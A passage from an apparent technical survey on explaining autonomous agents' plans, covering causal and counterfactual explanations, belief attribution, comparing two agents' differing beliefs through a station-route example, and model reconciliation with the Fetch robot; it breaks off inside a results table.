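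Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, extend the framework and estimate the errors that sampling introduces. They also compare the framework with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among players, which machine learning researchers use to divide a program's output among its inputs. They point out that common versions score each input separately, so they do not capture the effect of changing several inputs at once, which is what matters in the case of the message and the appointment.

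Other methods look for the factors that most affect the value of the agent's situation. For example, Elizalde and colleagues change one state factor at a time and measure how much the value changes. But a factor can change the value a lot without changing the choice. If a closed road added an hour to both routes to the station, A's expected journey would be much worse, but A would still choose the lift.

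### Agents that are unsure of the situation

An MDP assumes that the agent always knows its current state, but A does not know whether the user can manage stairs. The usual model for such agents is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The agent's policy assigns actions to beliefs instead of states.

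One could treat the belief itself as the state and run the same causal test, but the scores would depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides the probabilities. Suppose *p* can take the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Only 0 and 0.1 would make A choose the stairs, so MeanRESP's formula gives A's belief a score of 2/11, or about 0.18. If A could only believe that the user can or cannot manage stairs, the score would be 1/2, even though the belief is necessary for the choice in both cases.

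In *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information*, Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) instead place the agent in a "mirror" world, identical to the original except that the agent can observe certain features perfectly. After a number of steps, they return it to the original world. The difference in its behaviour reflects its lack of information about those features.

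They measure the difference in two ways. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from having the information. In the station example, with minutes saved as the reward, it is the difference in expected time between each assistant's plan and the plan it would make if it knew whether the user could manage stairs. A's expected time would fall from 14 minutes to 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 10 = 13.6 minutes, a gain of 0.4 minutes. For B, with *p* at 0.05, it would fall from 11.5 to 10.2 minutes, a gain of 1.3. An assistant exactly at the threshold would gain most, about 3.5 minutes, because it expects both routes to take the same time.

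The other measure, the influence of information, compares how likely a particular behaviour is with and without the information, on a logarithmic scale. If a vehicle waits at a junction with probability 0.8 when its view is poor, but only 0.2 when it can see everything, the difference is two bits. Waiting would then look like an attempt to gather information. If the probability stayed at 0.8, the vehicle would probably be waiting for some other reason.

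How long the agent has the information can also matter. In an example by Mahmud and colleagues, a vehicle at a junction must estimate the traffic in two lanes, and its estimates get worse when it moves. It waits for a better estimate and then takes the slower of two routes, because it could get stuck in the middle of the junction without a clear view. With perfect information for one step, it waits less but still takes the slower route. With perfect information for several steps, it sometimes takes the faster one. A test that corrected the vehicle's belief for only one step would therefore have missed why it chose the slower route.

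Mahmud and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the effect between the two lanes, but a passenger can't tell from the resulting scores whether knowing about only one lane would have helped. If knowing about either lane alone saved the vehicle no time and knowing about both saved ten seconds, each lane would still get a score of five seconds.

The mirror world always gives the agent the truth, so it tests the effect of the knowledge the agent lacks. Testing whether a particular mistaken belief was necessary for the choice would still require replacing that belief while leaving the rest of the agent's uncertainty unchanged.

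### Judging a plan with hindsight

A listener who knows the outcome can easily overlook the agent's uncertainty. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) describes a robot that searches a grid for a missing target. At first, the target is equally likely to be in any cell. Finding it is worth 500, and visiting a cell that the user has marked is worth 3. After the robot finds the target, the user draws a path that goes through the marked cell to the target and asks why the robot did not take it.

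In that run, the user's path would have earned a reward of 334, compared with the robot's 270. Kraske and colleagues therefore compare the robot's policy with the user's path over all the places where the target might have been. The expected frequency of finding the target, with later finds counting for less, is 0.731 under the robot's policy and 0.296 on the user's path. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and including the marked cell gives values of about 366 for the robot's policy and about 150 for the user's path.

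Kraske and colleagues' method holds the belief fixed and changes the plan. To confirm that uncertainty about the target's position caused the robot's choice, one would also have the robot plan with that position known. They acknowledge that their comparison is somewhat unfair to the user, whose path is a fixed sequence of moves, whereas the robot can react to what it observes on the way. Part of the robot's advantage may come from that ability, and a user who could also react might have done nearly as well.

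### Causes in other agents' behaviour

When several agents interact, one agent often acts because of what the others do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method for explaining such actions, and tests it on self-driving vehicles. CEMA needs only a program that can simulate how the scene might continue. It avoids a fixed structural causal model because such a model would become very large with many vehicles and need frequent rebuilding as traffic changed.

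In one scenario, a car cuts in front of a self-driving vehicle and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving vehicle changes lanes. To explain the lane change, CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before it happened. It then simulates 100 ways events could have unfolded, with different goals for the other car, and records in which simulations the self-driving vehicle changes lanes.

CEMA derives two kinds of explanation from these simulations. To explain the purpose of the lane change, it compares the average journey time, risk of collision and other outcomes with and without the change. Journey time differs most, so the explanation is that the vehicle changed lanes to arrive sooner. To find what in the traffic caused the change, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other car does. The other car's slowing down is among the features with the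 largest weights.

In four driving scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with experts' written explanations. The main causes stayed the same when Gyevnar and colleagues added traffic to bring a scene to 20 vehicles, which gave CEMA 180 features to choose from. The main causes also stayed much the same with far fewer simulations.

The causes CEMA identifies are events, such as another car braking, and the vehicle can respond to an event only if it detects it. The general definition allows for limited observation, but in the tests the vehicle had a full view of the nearby traffic, so its beliefs matched the events. With a faulty sensor, its beliefs would differ from the events, and to test which caused a choice, researchers would have to change the vehicle's belief separately from the traffic.

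The vehicle could not observe the other drivers' goals, so it had to estimate how likely each one was. Gyevnar and colleagues evened out these estimates in the simulations until all behaviours were about equally likely, and the weights of the causes barely changed. That is reassuring if the predictions are poor, but it also suggests that the weights are little help in identifying which of the vehicle's beliefs about other drivers mattered.

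Some related work assigns responsibility for outcomes. According to Nashed and colleagues, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) builds causal models of several agents with limited observations and examines what would have happened if they had acted differently. It also considers how an agent could manipulate its own degree of responsibility. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025) divide the effect of one agent's action on the outcome among the other agents and environment variables that transmitted it. Both papers trace an action's consequences, which can be useful after an accident, but they do not identify the belief that led to the action.

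### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

An observer without access to an agent's program cannot set the agent's beliefs. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) argues that such an observer needs knowledge of similar agents to say what a particular agent would have done in different circumstances. In its experiment, agents collect either green or red pills, depending on which kind earned them a reward in training. An observer who knows both types can watch an agent, infer which type it probably is, and predict what it would have done in a different setting.

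Bayesian theory of mind applies this idea to beliefs. The observer assumes a model of how agents with different beliefs would act, and then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the action to the probable belief. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent usually, but not always, takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

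P(action | belief) ∝ exp(−expected cost of reaching the goal by that action)

Suppose an observer thinks an assistant is equally likely to believe that *p* = 0.9 or that *p* = 0.05, and then sees it choose the lift. With time measured in minutes, an assistant with the first belief almost always chooses the lift, while one with the second does so with a probability of about 0.08. The observer should therefore be about 93 per cent sure that the assistant holds the first belief.

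The observer learns much less from the choice if both beliefs lie above the threshold. An assistant with *p* at 0.2 would choose the lift with a probability of 0.88, so seeing that choice raises the observer's confidence that *p* is 0.9 rather than 0.2 from 50 to only 53 per cent. If the observer is wrong about the goal, even the first conclusion fails, since some assistants may prefer lifts.

### Which of the inferred beliefs explains the action

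Most of an agent's beliefs would make poor explanations of its actions. Ying and colleagues illustrate this with Sally, who is emptying her fruit basket to look for her keys. She no doubt believes that she owns a fruit basket, but a friend wondering what she was doing would rather hear that she thinks her keys might be in it.

They propose three scores for a statement φ about an agent's beliefs. In their model, "the player believes the key is in box 1" is true if the player assigns that a probability above some threshold. "The player knows the key is in box 1" also requires the key to be there.

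Accuracy is the probability that the statement φ is true, given everything the observer has seen. Informativity is how much φ would change the beliefs of a listener who can see the scene but has not drawn conclusions from the agent's actions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this change, and it is zero if φ leaves the listener's beliefs unchanged.

Causal relevance combines three quantities. In the formulas, a stands for the actions since the agent's beliefs last changed, "past" for everything before that, and do(…) for an intervention:

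Necessity(φ) = P(actions other than a | do(φ = false), past)

Sufficiency(φ) = P(a | do(φ = true), past)

Normality(φ) = P(φ = true | past)

Necessity and sufficiency here are probabilities, because the observer is unsure of the agent's other beliefs and the agent does not always choose the cheapest action. Normality is how likely the belief was in the first place. Ying and colleagues include it because earlier experiments found that people prefer to cite unusual causes when several were necessary, and usual ones when several would have been sufficient. The score is

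Causal relevance = [(1 − Normality) × Necessity]^α × [Normality × Sufficiency]^β

where α and β are weights that the researchers fit to the data.

In the station example with two possible beliefs, setting the statement "the assistant thinks you probably can't manage stairs" to false makes the assistant take the stairs with a probability of 0.92, so the statement's necessity is 0.92. Its sufficiency is practically 1 and its normality is 0.5. With both weights at 1, its causal relevance is (0.5 × 0.92) × (0.5 × 1) = 0.23. Every such assistant believes that the lift route takes 14 minutes, so that belief has a normality of 1 and a causal relevance of 0. The formula therefore leaves out beliefs that the agent was bound to have, even if they were necessary for the plan.

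### How people choose among beliefs

To compare the scores with people's judgements, Ying and colleagues recruited 41 participants in the United States, who watched animations of a player who had to find keys and unlock doors to reach a treasure chest. Some keys were in closed boxes, and in many scenes the player had a false belief and had to change plans after opening an empty box. After each animation, participants ranked three plausible statements about the player's beliefs. Ying and colleagues describe six maps with three versions each, which makes 18 scenes, but they also report that each participant completed 21.

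The researchers then calculated how well each score predicted the average rankings.

| Scores used | Correlation with human rankings | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.29–0.42 |
| Informativity | 0.43 | 0.36–0.48 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 | 0.76–0.82 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.77–0.84 |

Causal relevance alone did nearly as well as all three scores together. There was still some room for improvement, since the rankings of one half of the participants correlated at 0.94 with those of the other half.

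The researchers chose the weights that gave the highest correlation with these same rankings, which inflates the correlations for all the models. The comparison between causal relevance and the combination of accuracy and informativity is still reasonably fair in this respect, because each has two weights. The weights themselves are less reliable. The causal model's weight for sufficiency came out at 10, the highest value they tried, so the experiment doesn't show how much more sufficiency counts than necessity.

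The instructions may also have favoured causal relevance. They did not mention explanation, but they told participants to consider "which statements feel most natural to say when you see the player's actions", which encourages people to connect the belief with the action. The two leading models' predictions also agreed in many scenes and correlated at 0.81. Ying and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not clearly separate the two models.

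The rankings show which beliefs people would mention, but they don't measure whether an observer can identify an agent's beliefs correctly. In one scene where the models failed, the player walks to box 3, although box 2 is closer to both the player and the goal. The causal model gave a low score to the statement that the player thinks the red key is in box 2 or box 3, because a player with that belief should have checked the closer box first. People ranked the statement higher, perhaps because they allowed for a player who plans badly or because they read the statement differently. An observer who assumes that the agent plans well will attribute a detour like this to a belief the agent may never have had.

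## Why two agents with different information choose different plans

An analyst can test whether a belief caused a choice by replacing it with a different belief and checking whether the choice changes. When two agents choose differently, the analyst can use one agent's belief as the replacement for the other's. If assistant B switches to the lift when given A's belief about the ankle, and nothing else about B changes, their different beliefs about the ankle explain why their plans differed.

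Agents often differ in several ways at once, and the effect of one difference can depend on another. The exchange test therefore covers every combination:

1. List everything that differs between the two agents.
2. Give one agent the other's version of one item, leave the rest as it was, and have it plan again.
3. Do the same for every combination of items.

### Exchanging two beliefs

Suppose the lift may be out of order, and the user would then have to spend 10 more minutes walking to another one. If the probability of this is *q*, the expected time for the lift route is 14 + 10*q* minutes. A has checked the station's website and sets *q* at 0, while B has not and sets it at 0.5. As before, A puts the probability *p* that the user cannot manage stairs at 0.9, and B puts it at 0.05.

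The table gives the expected minutes for every combination of the two beliefs. The last two columns repeat the test for a milder message, about a sore foot, after which A sets *p* at only 0.2.

| Belief about the user | Belief about the lift | Stairs / lift (A's *p* = 0.9) | Choice | Stairs / lift (A's *p* = 0.2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 37 / 14 | lift | 16 / 14 | lift |
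| A's | B's | 37 / 19 | lift | 16 / 19 | stairs |
| B's | A's | 11.5 / 14 | stairs | 11.5 / 14 | stairs |
| B's | B's | 11.5 / 19 | stairs | 11.5 / 19 | stairs |

When A's *p* is 0.9, the choice of plan depends only on the belief about the user. The agents also disagree about the lift, but this doesn't affect their plans, so an explanation that mentioned it would be misleading.

With A's *p* at 0.2, B takes the lift only if it receives both of A's beliefs. If it receives just one, it still takes the stairs, so an analyst who gave B one belief at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Replacing A's beliefs one at a time shows that each is necessary for A's plan, because A switches to the stairs on receiving either of B's beliefs.

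The lift is quicker when *p* is above (4 + 10*q*)/30. That threshold is about 0.13 for an agent that is sure the lift works and 0.3 for one that puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.5. Their disagreement about the lift therefore leads them to choose different plans only if *p* lies between these two values.

### Dividing the difference among its causes

*Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) presents a similar method for explaining why a quantity changed, for example why a person's credit score rose between two dates. The score depends on inputs, such as income, and on a mechanism, the function that computes the score from them. The method replaces the old inputs and mechanism with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step as that component's share. Anything that stayed the same gets no share, and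 the shares add up to the total change. With two agents, the beliefs would be the inputs and the planner would be the mechanism.

An item's share of the credit can depend on which items the analyst has already replaced. With A's *p* at 0.2, B switches plans only once it has both beliefs, so whichever it receives second would get all the credit. Budhathoki and colleagues remove this dependence by using Shapley values, which average over all possible orders. Each belief then gets half the credit when A's *p* is 0.2, and the belief about the user gets all of it when A's *p* is 0.9.

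As with the two lanes of traffic at the junction, a user cannot tell from equal shares whether one fact is enough or B needs both. To decide what to tell B, the user needs the results for each combination of facts.

The shares also depend on what the analyst measures. With A's *p* at 0.9, A expects the lift to be 23 minutes quicker than the stairs, and B expects it to be 7.5 minutes slower. Of this 30.5-minute difference, 25.5 minutes come from the belief about the user and 5 from the belief about the lift. The belief about the lift gets a share even though it did not affect the choice.

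Shares can also be negative, as *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) points out for a version of the method that explains changes in whole distributions. Suppose A doubted the lift and B trusted it. A would still take the lift, because that plan takes 19 minutes and the alternative takes 37. Giving B the same doubt would make the lift less attractive to B, so the doubt's share would be negative. A chose the lift despite its doubt, so the doubt cannot be a reason for the difference between their plans.

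The main practical obstacle is that the number of combinations doubles with each added difference. Ten differences require 1,024 plans, and thirty require over a billion. Budhathoki and colleagues report that their method takes minutes with up to 30 inputs, but a planner may need minutes for a single plan. For more inputs, they test a sample of the combinations. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an option that needs less computation, which is to replace the causes in one fixed order. With A's *p* at 0.2, this method would credit only one of the two beliefs.

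### What it means to lack information

"B did not know about the ankle" is an incomplete explanation, because B's choice also depends on what it assumed instead. Leaving aside the doubt about the lift, B takes the stairs because it assumes a probability of 0.05, perhaps because few users have trouble with stairs. An agent that had not read the message either, but treated its ignorance as a probability of 0.5, would expect the stairs to take 25 minutes and the lift 14, so it would take the lift, as A does.

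*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) represents an agent with no information by a uniform distribution, which gives every possibility the same probability, or 0.5 each when there are two. But the result depends on how the model divides the possibilities. If the model listed ten states of health, only one of which ruled out the stairs, *p* would be 0.1 and the agent would take the stairs, because they would take 13 minutes instead of 14.

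An analyst with access to the program can avoid choosing a default by withholding the message, letting the agent form its belief as usual, and using the resulting probability. The explanation should then state the agent's assumption: "B had not read your message, so it assumed that you could manage the stairs, as most people can."

Agents with the same information can also hold different beliefs. Suppose B reads the message but still takes the stairs, because it considers a sprain a minor injury and sets *p* at only 0.1. Copying A's probability of 0.9 into B would change B's plan, but showing B the message would not. The analyst therefore has to exchange the evidence as well as the belief to establish that missing information explains the difference. If exchanging the belief changes the plan but exchanging the evidence does not, the agents interpret the evidence differently.

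B's model must also be able to represent the belief. If it has no entry for whether the user can manage stairs, there is no belief to exchange, and the explanation is that B cannot take the ankle into account at all. Krarup and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the planner and its user share the same names for actions, objects and properties, even if they disagree about the facts.

### Missing knowledge and missing actions

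Logic can describe ignorance without probabilities. Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, uses "only knowing". An agent that only knows certain statements knows everything that follows from them and nothing else. If neither a statement nor its negation follows, the agent does not know whether the statement is true.

Belle describes the world and the agent together in one theory:

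Σ = Σ₀ ∧ Σ_dyn ∧ O(Σ₀′ ∧ Σ_dyn)

Σ₀ contains the initial facts, Σ₀′ the agent's initial beliefs, and Σ_dyn the rules for how actions work. O stands for "only knows". The agent can be ignorant or wrong about the facts, but it knows the rules. Belle counts a plan as successful if it achieves the goal and the agent knows that it has.

In his example, a robot knows that glass objects are fragile and that fragile objects break when it drops them. It picks up an object, d, and drops it. The object is glass and breaks, but the robot did not know it was glass, so it does not know that it is now broken. Belle defines two ways to explain what went wrong:

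- **Missing knowledge** is the smallest set of true facts that the robot would have had to know for the same plan to succeed. Here, it is the fact that d is glass.
- **Missing actions** are those in the closest alternative plan that would have succeeded with the robot's original beliefs. Here, the robot would have checked whether d was glass before dropping it. This check is a sensing action, which changes what the robot knows but not the state of the object.

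Sometimes the explanation needs both a missing fact and an extra step. Another object, h, is metal and does not break when the robot drops it. Rapid cooling would make it fragile, but this works only on metal, and the robot does not know that h is metal. The explanation consists of this fact and the cooling step. If the robot had believed that h was not metal, the explanation would also list that false belief as one to remove.

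We have a similar choice when explaining the station example. We can say that B did not know about your ankle, which is missing knowledge, or that B did not check your messages, which is a missing sensing action. The first explanation is more useful to a user who wants to correct B now, and the second to a developer who wants B to find out for itself next time. Belle suggests adding knowledge only if the agent could not have learned enough by sensing.

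The definitions require a measure of how close two plans are. Belle proposes minimising the difference in their number of actions and in the number of changeable properties those actions involve. Two plans can have zero difference on both measures even if they share no actions. He also mentions cost as a possible measure, but leaves adding costs and optimality to the formal account for future work.

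Without costs, the account does little to explain why A and B chose different routes, because both routes reach the station and neither plan fails. A 20-minute deadline would make the definitions relevant, but B does not know whether the user can manage the stairs, so it cannot know that the stairs route will meet the deadline. The lift takes 14 minutes either way. An agent that had to know its plan would work would therefore take the lift even without knowing about the ankle. Belle also offers a weaker standard, under which the agent only has to consider success possible, and the stairs meet that standard too. B actually chose the stairs because they will very probably be quicker, which is a stronger belief than possibility but weaker than knowledge.

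Belle treats the user's knowledge as the truth, so he needs to represent only one agent's beliefs. We could compare A and B this way by putting A in the user's place, but only if A is right. If the message was about someone else's ankle, B was not missing any knowledge. The exchange test still applies, because A's false belief explains the difference between their plans as well as a true one would.

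### Ruling out a difference in goals or values

So far, 30 minutes has been the forecast delay for a user who cannot manage stairs. A designer could also use this number as a penalty, meaning the extra travel time the assistant would accept to spare the user a struggle on the stairs. Suppose a third assistant, C, sets the penalty at 3 minutes instead of 30. Even if C shares A's belief that *p* is 0.9, its total for the stairs is 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 12.7 minutes, which is below the lift's 14.

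If C already shares A's belief, the penalty alone explains why their plans differ. If C has B's belief that *p* is 0.05, C switches from the stairs to the lift only when both the belief and the penalty change. The list of differences must therefore include goals and values, which Winikoff also treats as separate from beliefs.

The same number in a planner's calculation can be a belief or a value. It is a belief if evidence could show it to be wrong. Records of past journeys could correct a forecast of 30 minutes, but they could not correct a penalty. If C underestimates the delay, the user can give it better information, but if C gives too little weight to the user's comfort, someone has to change its priorities.

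An observer who sees only the choice cannot distinguish these explanations, because the calculation uses only the product of the probability and the penalty. For example, a probability of 0.9 with a penalty of 3 and a probability of 0.09 with a penalty of 30 both add 2.7 minutes to the stairs. Stronger evidence of an injury would help distinguish them. If it raised *p* to nearly 1 in both cases, the assistant with the penalty of 30 would switch to the lift, while the one with the penalty of 3 would keep taking the stairs.

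### Ruling out a difference in planning ability

Agents with the same beliefs and values can still choose different plans. Krarup and colleagues define an agent's planning capability as a partial function from planning models to plans. It is partial because the agent may fail to find a plan for some models. If Π^A is A's model and C^A its planning capability, A and B disagree when

C^A(Π^A) ≠ C^B(Π^B)

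This includes cases where only one agent finds a plan. Krarup and colleagues apply the definition to a person and a planner, but it works equally well for two planners.

An analyst can separate the two sources of disagreement by having B plan with A's entire model. If the resulting plan, C^B(Π^A), is the same as A's, the difference between the models is enough to explain the disagreement. If B still takes the stairs, its planning ability is at least part of the reason. For example, B may stop searching as soon as it finds any route to the station.

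Krarup and colleagues give several reasons why agents' capabilities differ. Planners have limited time and memory, and they often return a valid plan rather than the best one. People differ in how well they understand a problem and how much effort they are willing to put into solving it. Some planners also make random choices, so an analyst should run B several times with its own beliefs before exchanging any. Otherwise, a change of plan after the exchange might be due to chance.

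An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, separate this failure from a lack of information. They start from expected regret, which is how far the agent's action falls short of the best action in each possible situation, averaged over the agent's beliefs. They divide it into two parts:

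expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information

The belief-action gap is how much worse an agent's action is than the best action given its beliefs. The second part is the value of information, which Mahmud and colleagues also measure.

When B takes the stairs with *p* at 0.05, the gap is zero, so its expected regret is just the 1.3 minutes that perfect information would save. If another assistant took the stairs with *p* at 0.9, nearly all of its expected regret would come from a gap of 23 minutes. That assistant could avoid most of its regret by acting on the information it already has, while B could reduce its regret only by getting better information.

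Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, a language model that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small maze. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activations and its values from its choices. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, even though its decoded beliefs became less certain. This suggests that reasoning helped the model act on its information rather than form a clearer picture of the maze.

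However, the value estimates predicted only 29.2 per cent of the model's actions in a held-out test before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing among the four directions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from misjudging what the model was trying to do. In three further examples that do not depend on these estimates, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way.

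### Comparing the policies of trained agents

Many agents learn a policy through reinforcement learning and have no separate list of beliefs to exchange. Researchers can still compare these agents' behaviour, though *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two works under policy comparison.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) presents DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that finds situations where two agents would act differently. One agent acts while the algorithm checks what the other would do in each state. When their choices differ, the algorithm lets the other agent follow its own policy for a few steps, records where it ends up, and returns it to the point of disagreement. The agents later swap roles. The algorithm ranks the disagreements by how much the resulting states differ in value, using both agents' valuations, and shows the most important ones as short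 video clips.

Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 participants, who watched agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The expert agent scored 110,000 points on average. A second agent, with half as much training, scored 50,000, and a third, with full training but reduced perception of oncoming cars, scored 55,000. For all three pairs of agents, participants who saw the disagreements identified the better player significantly more often than those who saw a separate summary of each agent. The advantage was less consistent in a second study, in which 45 participants compared the priorities of driving agents.

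The clips help people see which agent plays better, but not why. A frog that hops in front of a car may not have perceived the car or may not have learned to avoid it. The algorithm puts both agents in the same state, but the agent with reduced perception has less information about that state. Even an exchange test would be harder to interpret here than with A and B, because this agent learned its policy with limited information and might not be able to use a full view of the road.

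Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, used a similar comparison to help people judge whether an agent had improved. The 280 participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid game, and most then saw its old and updated policies side by side. When an update made the agent worse overall, participants judged it correctly 72.7 per cent of the time if the demonstration used a board on which the two policies' scores differed most, but 42.0 per cent of the time if it used the board on which they had given their corrections. The policies came from agents trained with different preferences, so the study did not test whether people could recognise a difference in information.

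Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do try to identify the reason for a disagreement. They attribute it to different preferences if it meets three conditions:

1. Both agents are confident in their choices.
2. They value the current state about equally.
3. After following their own policies for a set number of steps, they value the states they have reached about equally.

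If one agent ends up much less satisfied than the other, Gajcin and colleagues take this as a sign that it is less capable. They tested the method on two driving agents that had to merge into another lane, one trained to favour safety and the other speed.

The method has no category for differences in information. A and B could meet all three of its conditions. Each is confident in its route, they expect journeys of 14 and 11.5 minutes, and neither has reason to change its estimate until the user reaches the stairs. Their disagreement would be classified as a difference in preferences, although both want the quickest route and differ only in what they know about the user.

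## Explaining a plan to a person whose picture of the task differs

Exchanging beliefs between two agents shows which beliefs account for the difference in their plans. A similar comparison can help a person who doesn't see why an agent chose its plan. The agent works out where the person's picture of the task differs from its own, and corrects the points that make the plan look wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced this approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected that planners had mostly explained their plans in terms of their own models of the task, a "soliloquy" that helps only listeners who already share the model.

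### Two models and a set of corrections

Model reconciliation compares the agent's own planning model, Mᴿ (R for robot), with Mᴴ, the model that the person believes the agent is using. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) point out in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that Mᴴ is only the agent's estimate of what the person believes, written in the agent's own format. The two models can differ in any part, including the goal.

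Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not reach the goal there, and let C*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. The agent's plan is the best in its own model, so C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). The plan puzzles the person if it fails in Mᴴ or if Mᴴ contains a cheaper one. An explanation is a set of corrections E that makes the plan the best in the person's model too:

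C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂), where M̂ = Mᴴ + E

In the station example, a friend who has not heard that the user has sprained an ankle expects the stairs to take 10 minutes and the lift 14. Telling the friend about the sprain is enough to make the lift the better route in the friend's model.

If the person asks about a particular foil, the plan only has to work in the corrected model and cost less than that foil. Chakraborti and colleagues' original definition was looser still, requiring only that the corrections narrow the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost in the person's model. It treated optimality as a separate requirement.

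To count corrections, the method rewrites each model as a set of short statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm" or "the robot starts at location 1". Each correction adds a missing statement or removes a false one.

### The robot that tucks in its arm

Both papers use the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. Before it moves, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot can lower its torso separately by crouching.

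The robot has to carry a block to another location. Its plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move, and put down the block. The person expects only three and asks why the robot tucks in its arm. Their model lacks three facts:

- the arm rule: the robot can move only with its arm tucked in;
- the torso rule: the robot can move only with its torso lowered;
- the tuck effect: tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

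With each action costing the same, one can work out what the person would expect after learning any combination of these facts.

| Facts the person has learned | Best plan in the person's model | Robot's plan in that model |
|---|---|---|
| None | move straight away (3 actions) | one action too long |
| Arm rule | tuck, then move (4) | best |
| Torso rule | crouch, then move (4) | fails |
| Tuck effect | move straight away (3) | one action too long |
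| Arm rule, torso rule | tuck, crouch, then move (5) | fails |
| Arm rule, tuck effect | tuck, then move (4) | best |
| Torso rule, tuck effect | tuck or crouch, then move (4) | tied for best |
| All three | tuck, then move (4) | best |

The shortest explanation is the arm rule alone: "I can move only with my arm tucked in." The person can then no longer think of a shorter plan. But if they later learn the torso rule, they will think the robot also has to crouch and that its plan leaves out this step. The plan will make sense to them again only once they learn about the tuck effect.

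### Four requirements and the explanations that meet them

Chakraborti and colleagues judge explanations by four requirements. An explanation is complete if the plan is the best one in the person's corrected model. It is concise if it contains few corrections. It is monotonic if the plan stays the best one after any further true corrections. Computability is how easily the agent can find the explanation.

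Teachers often give complete explanations that are not monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues mention schools that teach Newtonian physics and leave relativity to university.

The simplest explanation to compute is a model patch, which lists every difference between the agent's model and the person's. It is complete and monotonic, but it can be very long. A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan, so it can omit an important difference if the person is mistaken about an action the agent avoided. For example, if a user wrongly believes that an escalator at the station is running, a plan patch for a route that uses the lift will not correct that belief.

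A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan the best one. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that also keeps it the best after any further corrections. An approximate version of the minimally complete explanation replaces the full test of whether the plan is best with quicker checks.

| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Corrections for Fetch |
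|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | not always | yes | not always | yes | 3 |
| Model patch | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | not always | depends on the problem | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | depends on the problem | 2 |
| Approximate minimally complete | not always | yes | not always | yes | 1 |

Fetch has two minimally monotonic explanations. One consists of the arm rule and the tuck effect, and the other of the torso rule and the tuck effect. Both papers give the second, but it leaves the person believing that crouching would work as well as tucking, so it does not answer the question "why didn't you just crouch?" Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation of why the plan is best as covering every foil, but this fails when a foil ties with the plan.

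The gap could also cause an accident. Someone who drives the robot after receiving only those two corrections might make it crouch and set off with its arm stretched out. The explanation justifies this one plan, but the person may still not know enough to operate the robot.

### Searching through possible models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the algorithm starts from the person's model and tries corrections in order of number:

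1. Take the model with the fewest corrections so far.
2. Find the lowest cost of any plan in it.
3. If the agent's plan has that cost, return the corrections.
4. Otherwise, add each remaining correction in turn, store the resulting models, and return to step 1.

The algorithm tests smaller sets of corrections first, so the first set that works is a shortest explanation. For Fetch, it tests the uncorrected model and then single corrections until it reaches the arm rule.

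Among sets of equal size, the algorithm first tries corrections that concern the agent's plan or the best plan in the current model, because other corrections cannot change which of the two is better.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the agent's model and removes facts the person lacks, looking for the largest set of facts for which removing any subset leaves the verdict on the plan unchanged. The remaining facts form the explanation. With Fetch, removing the tuck effect makes the plan fail, so the algorithm skips every larger set that includes that effect. The explanation can omit the arm rule or the torso rule, but not both.

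Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: stacking blocks, directing a planetary rover and delivering packages. To create each person's model, they randomly deleted conditions and effects from the agent's model.

| Domain | All differences | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Search time, seconds | Minimally monotonic | Search time, seconds |
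|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 10 | 4–8 | 2–3 | 12–127 | 3–5 | 305–1,101 |
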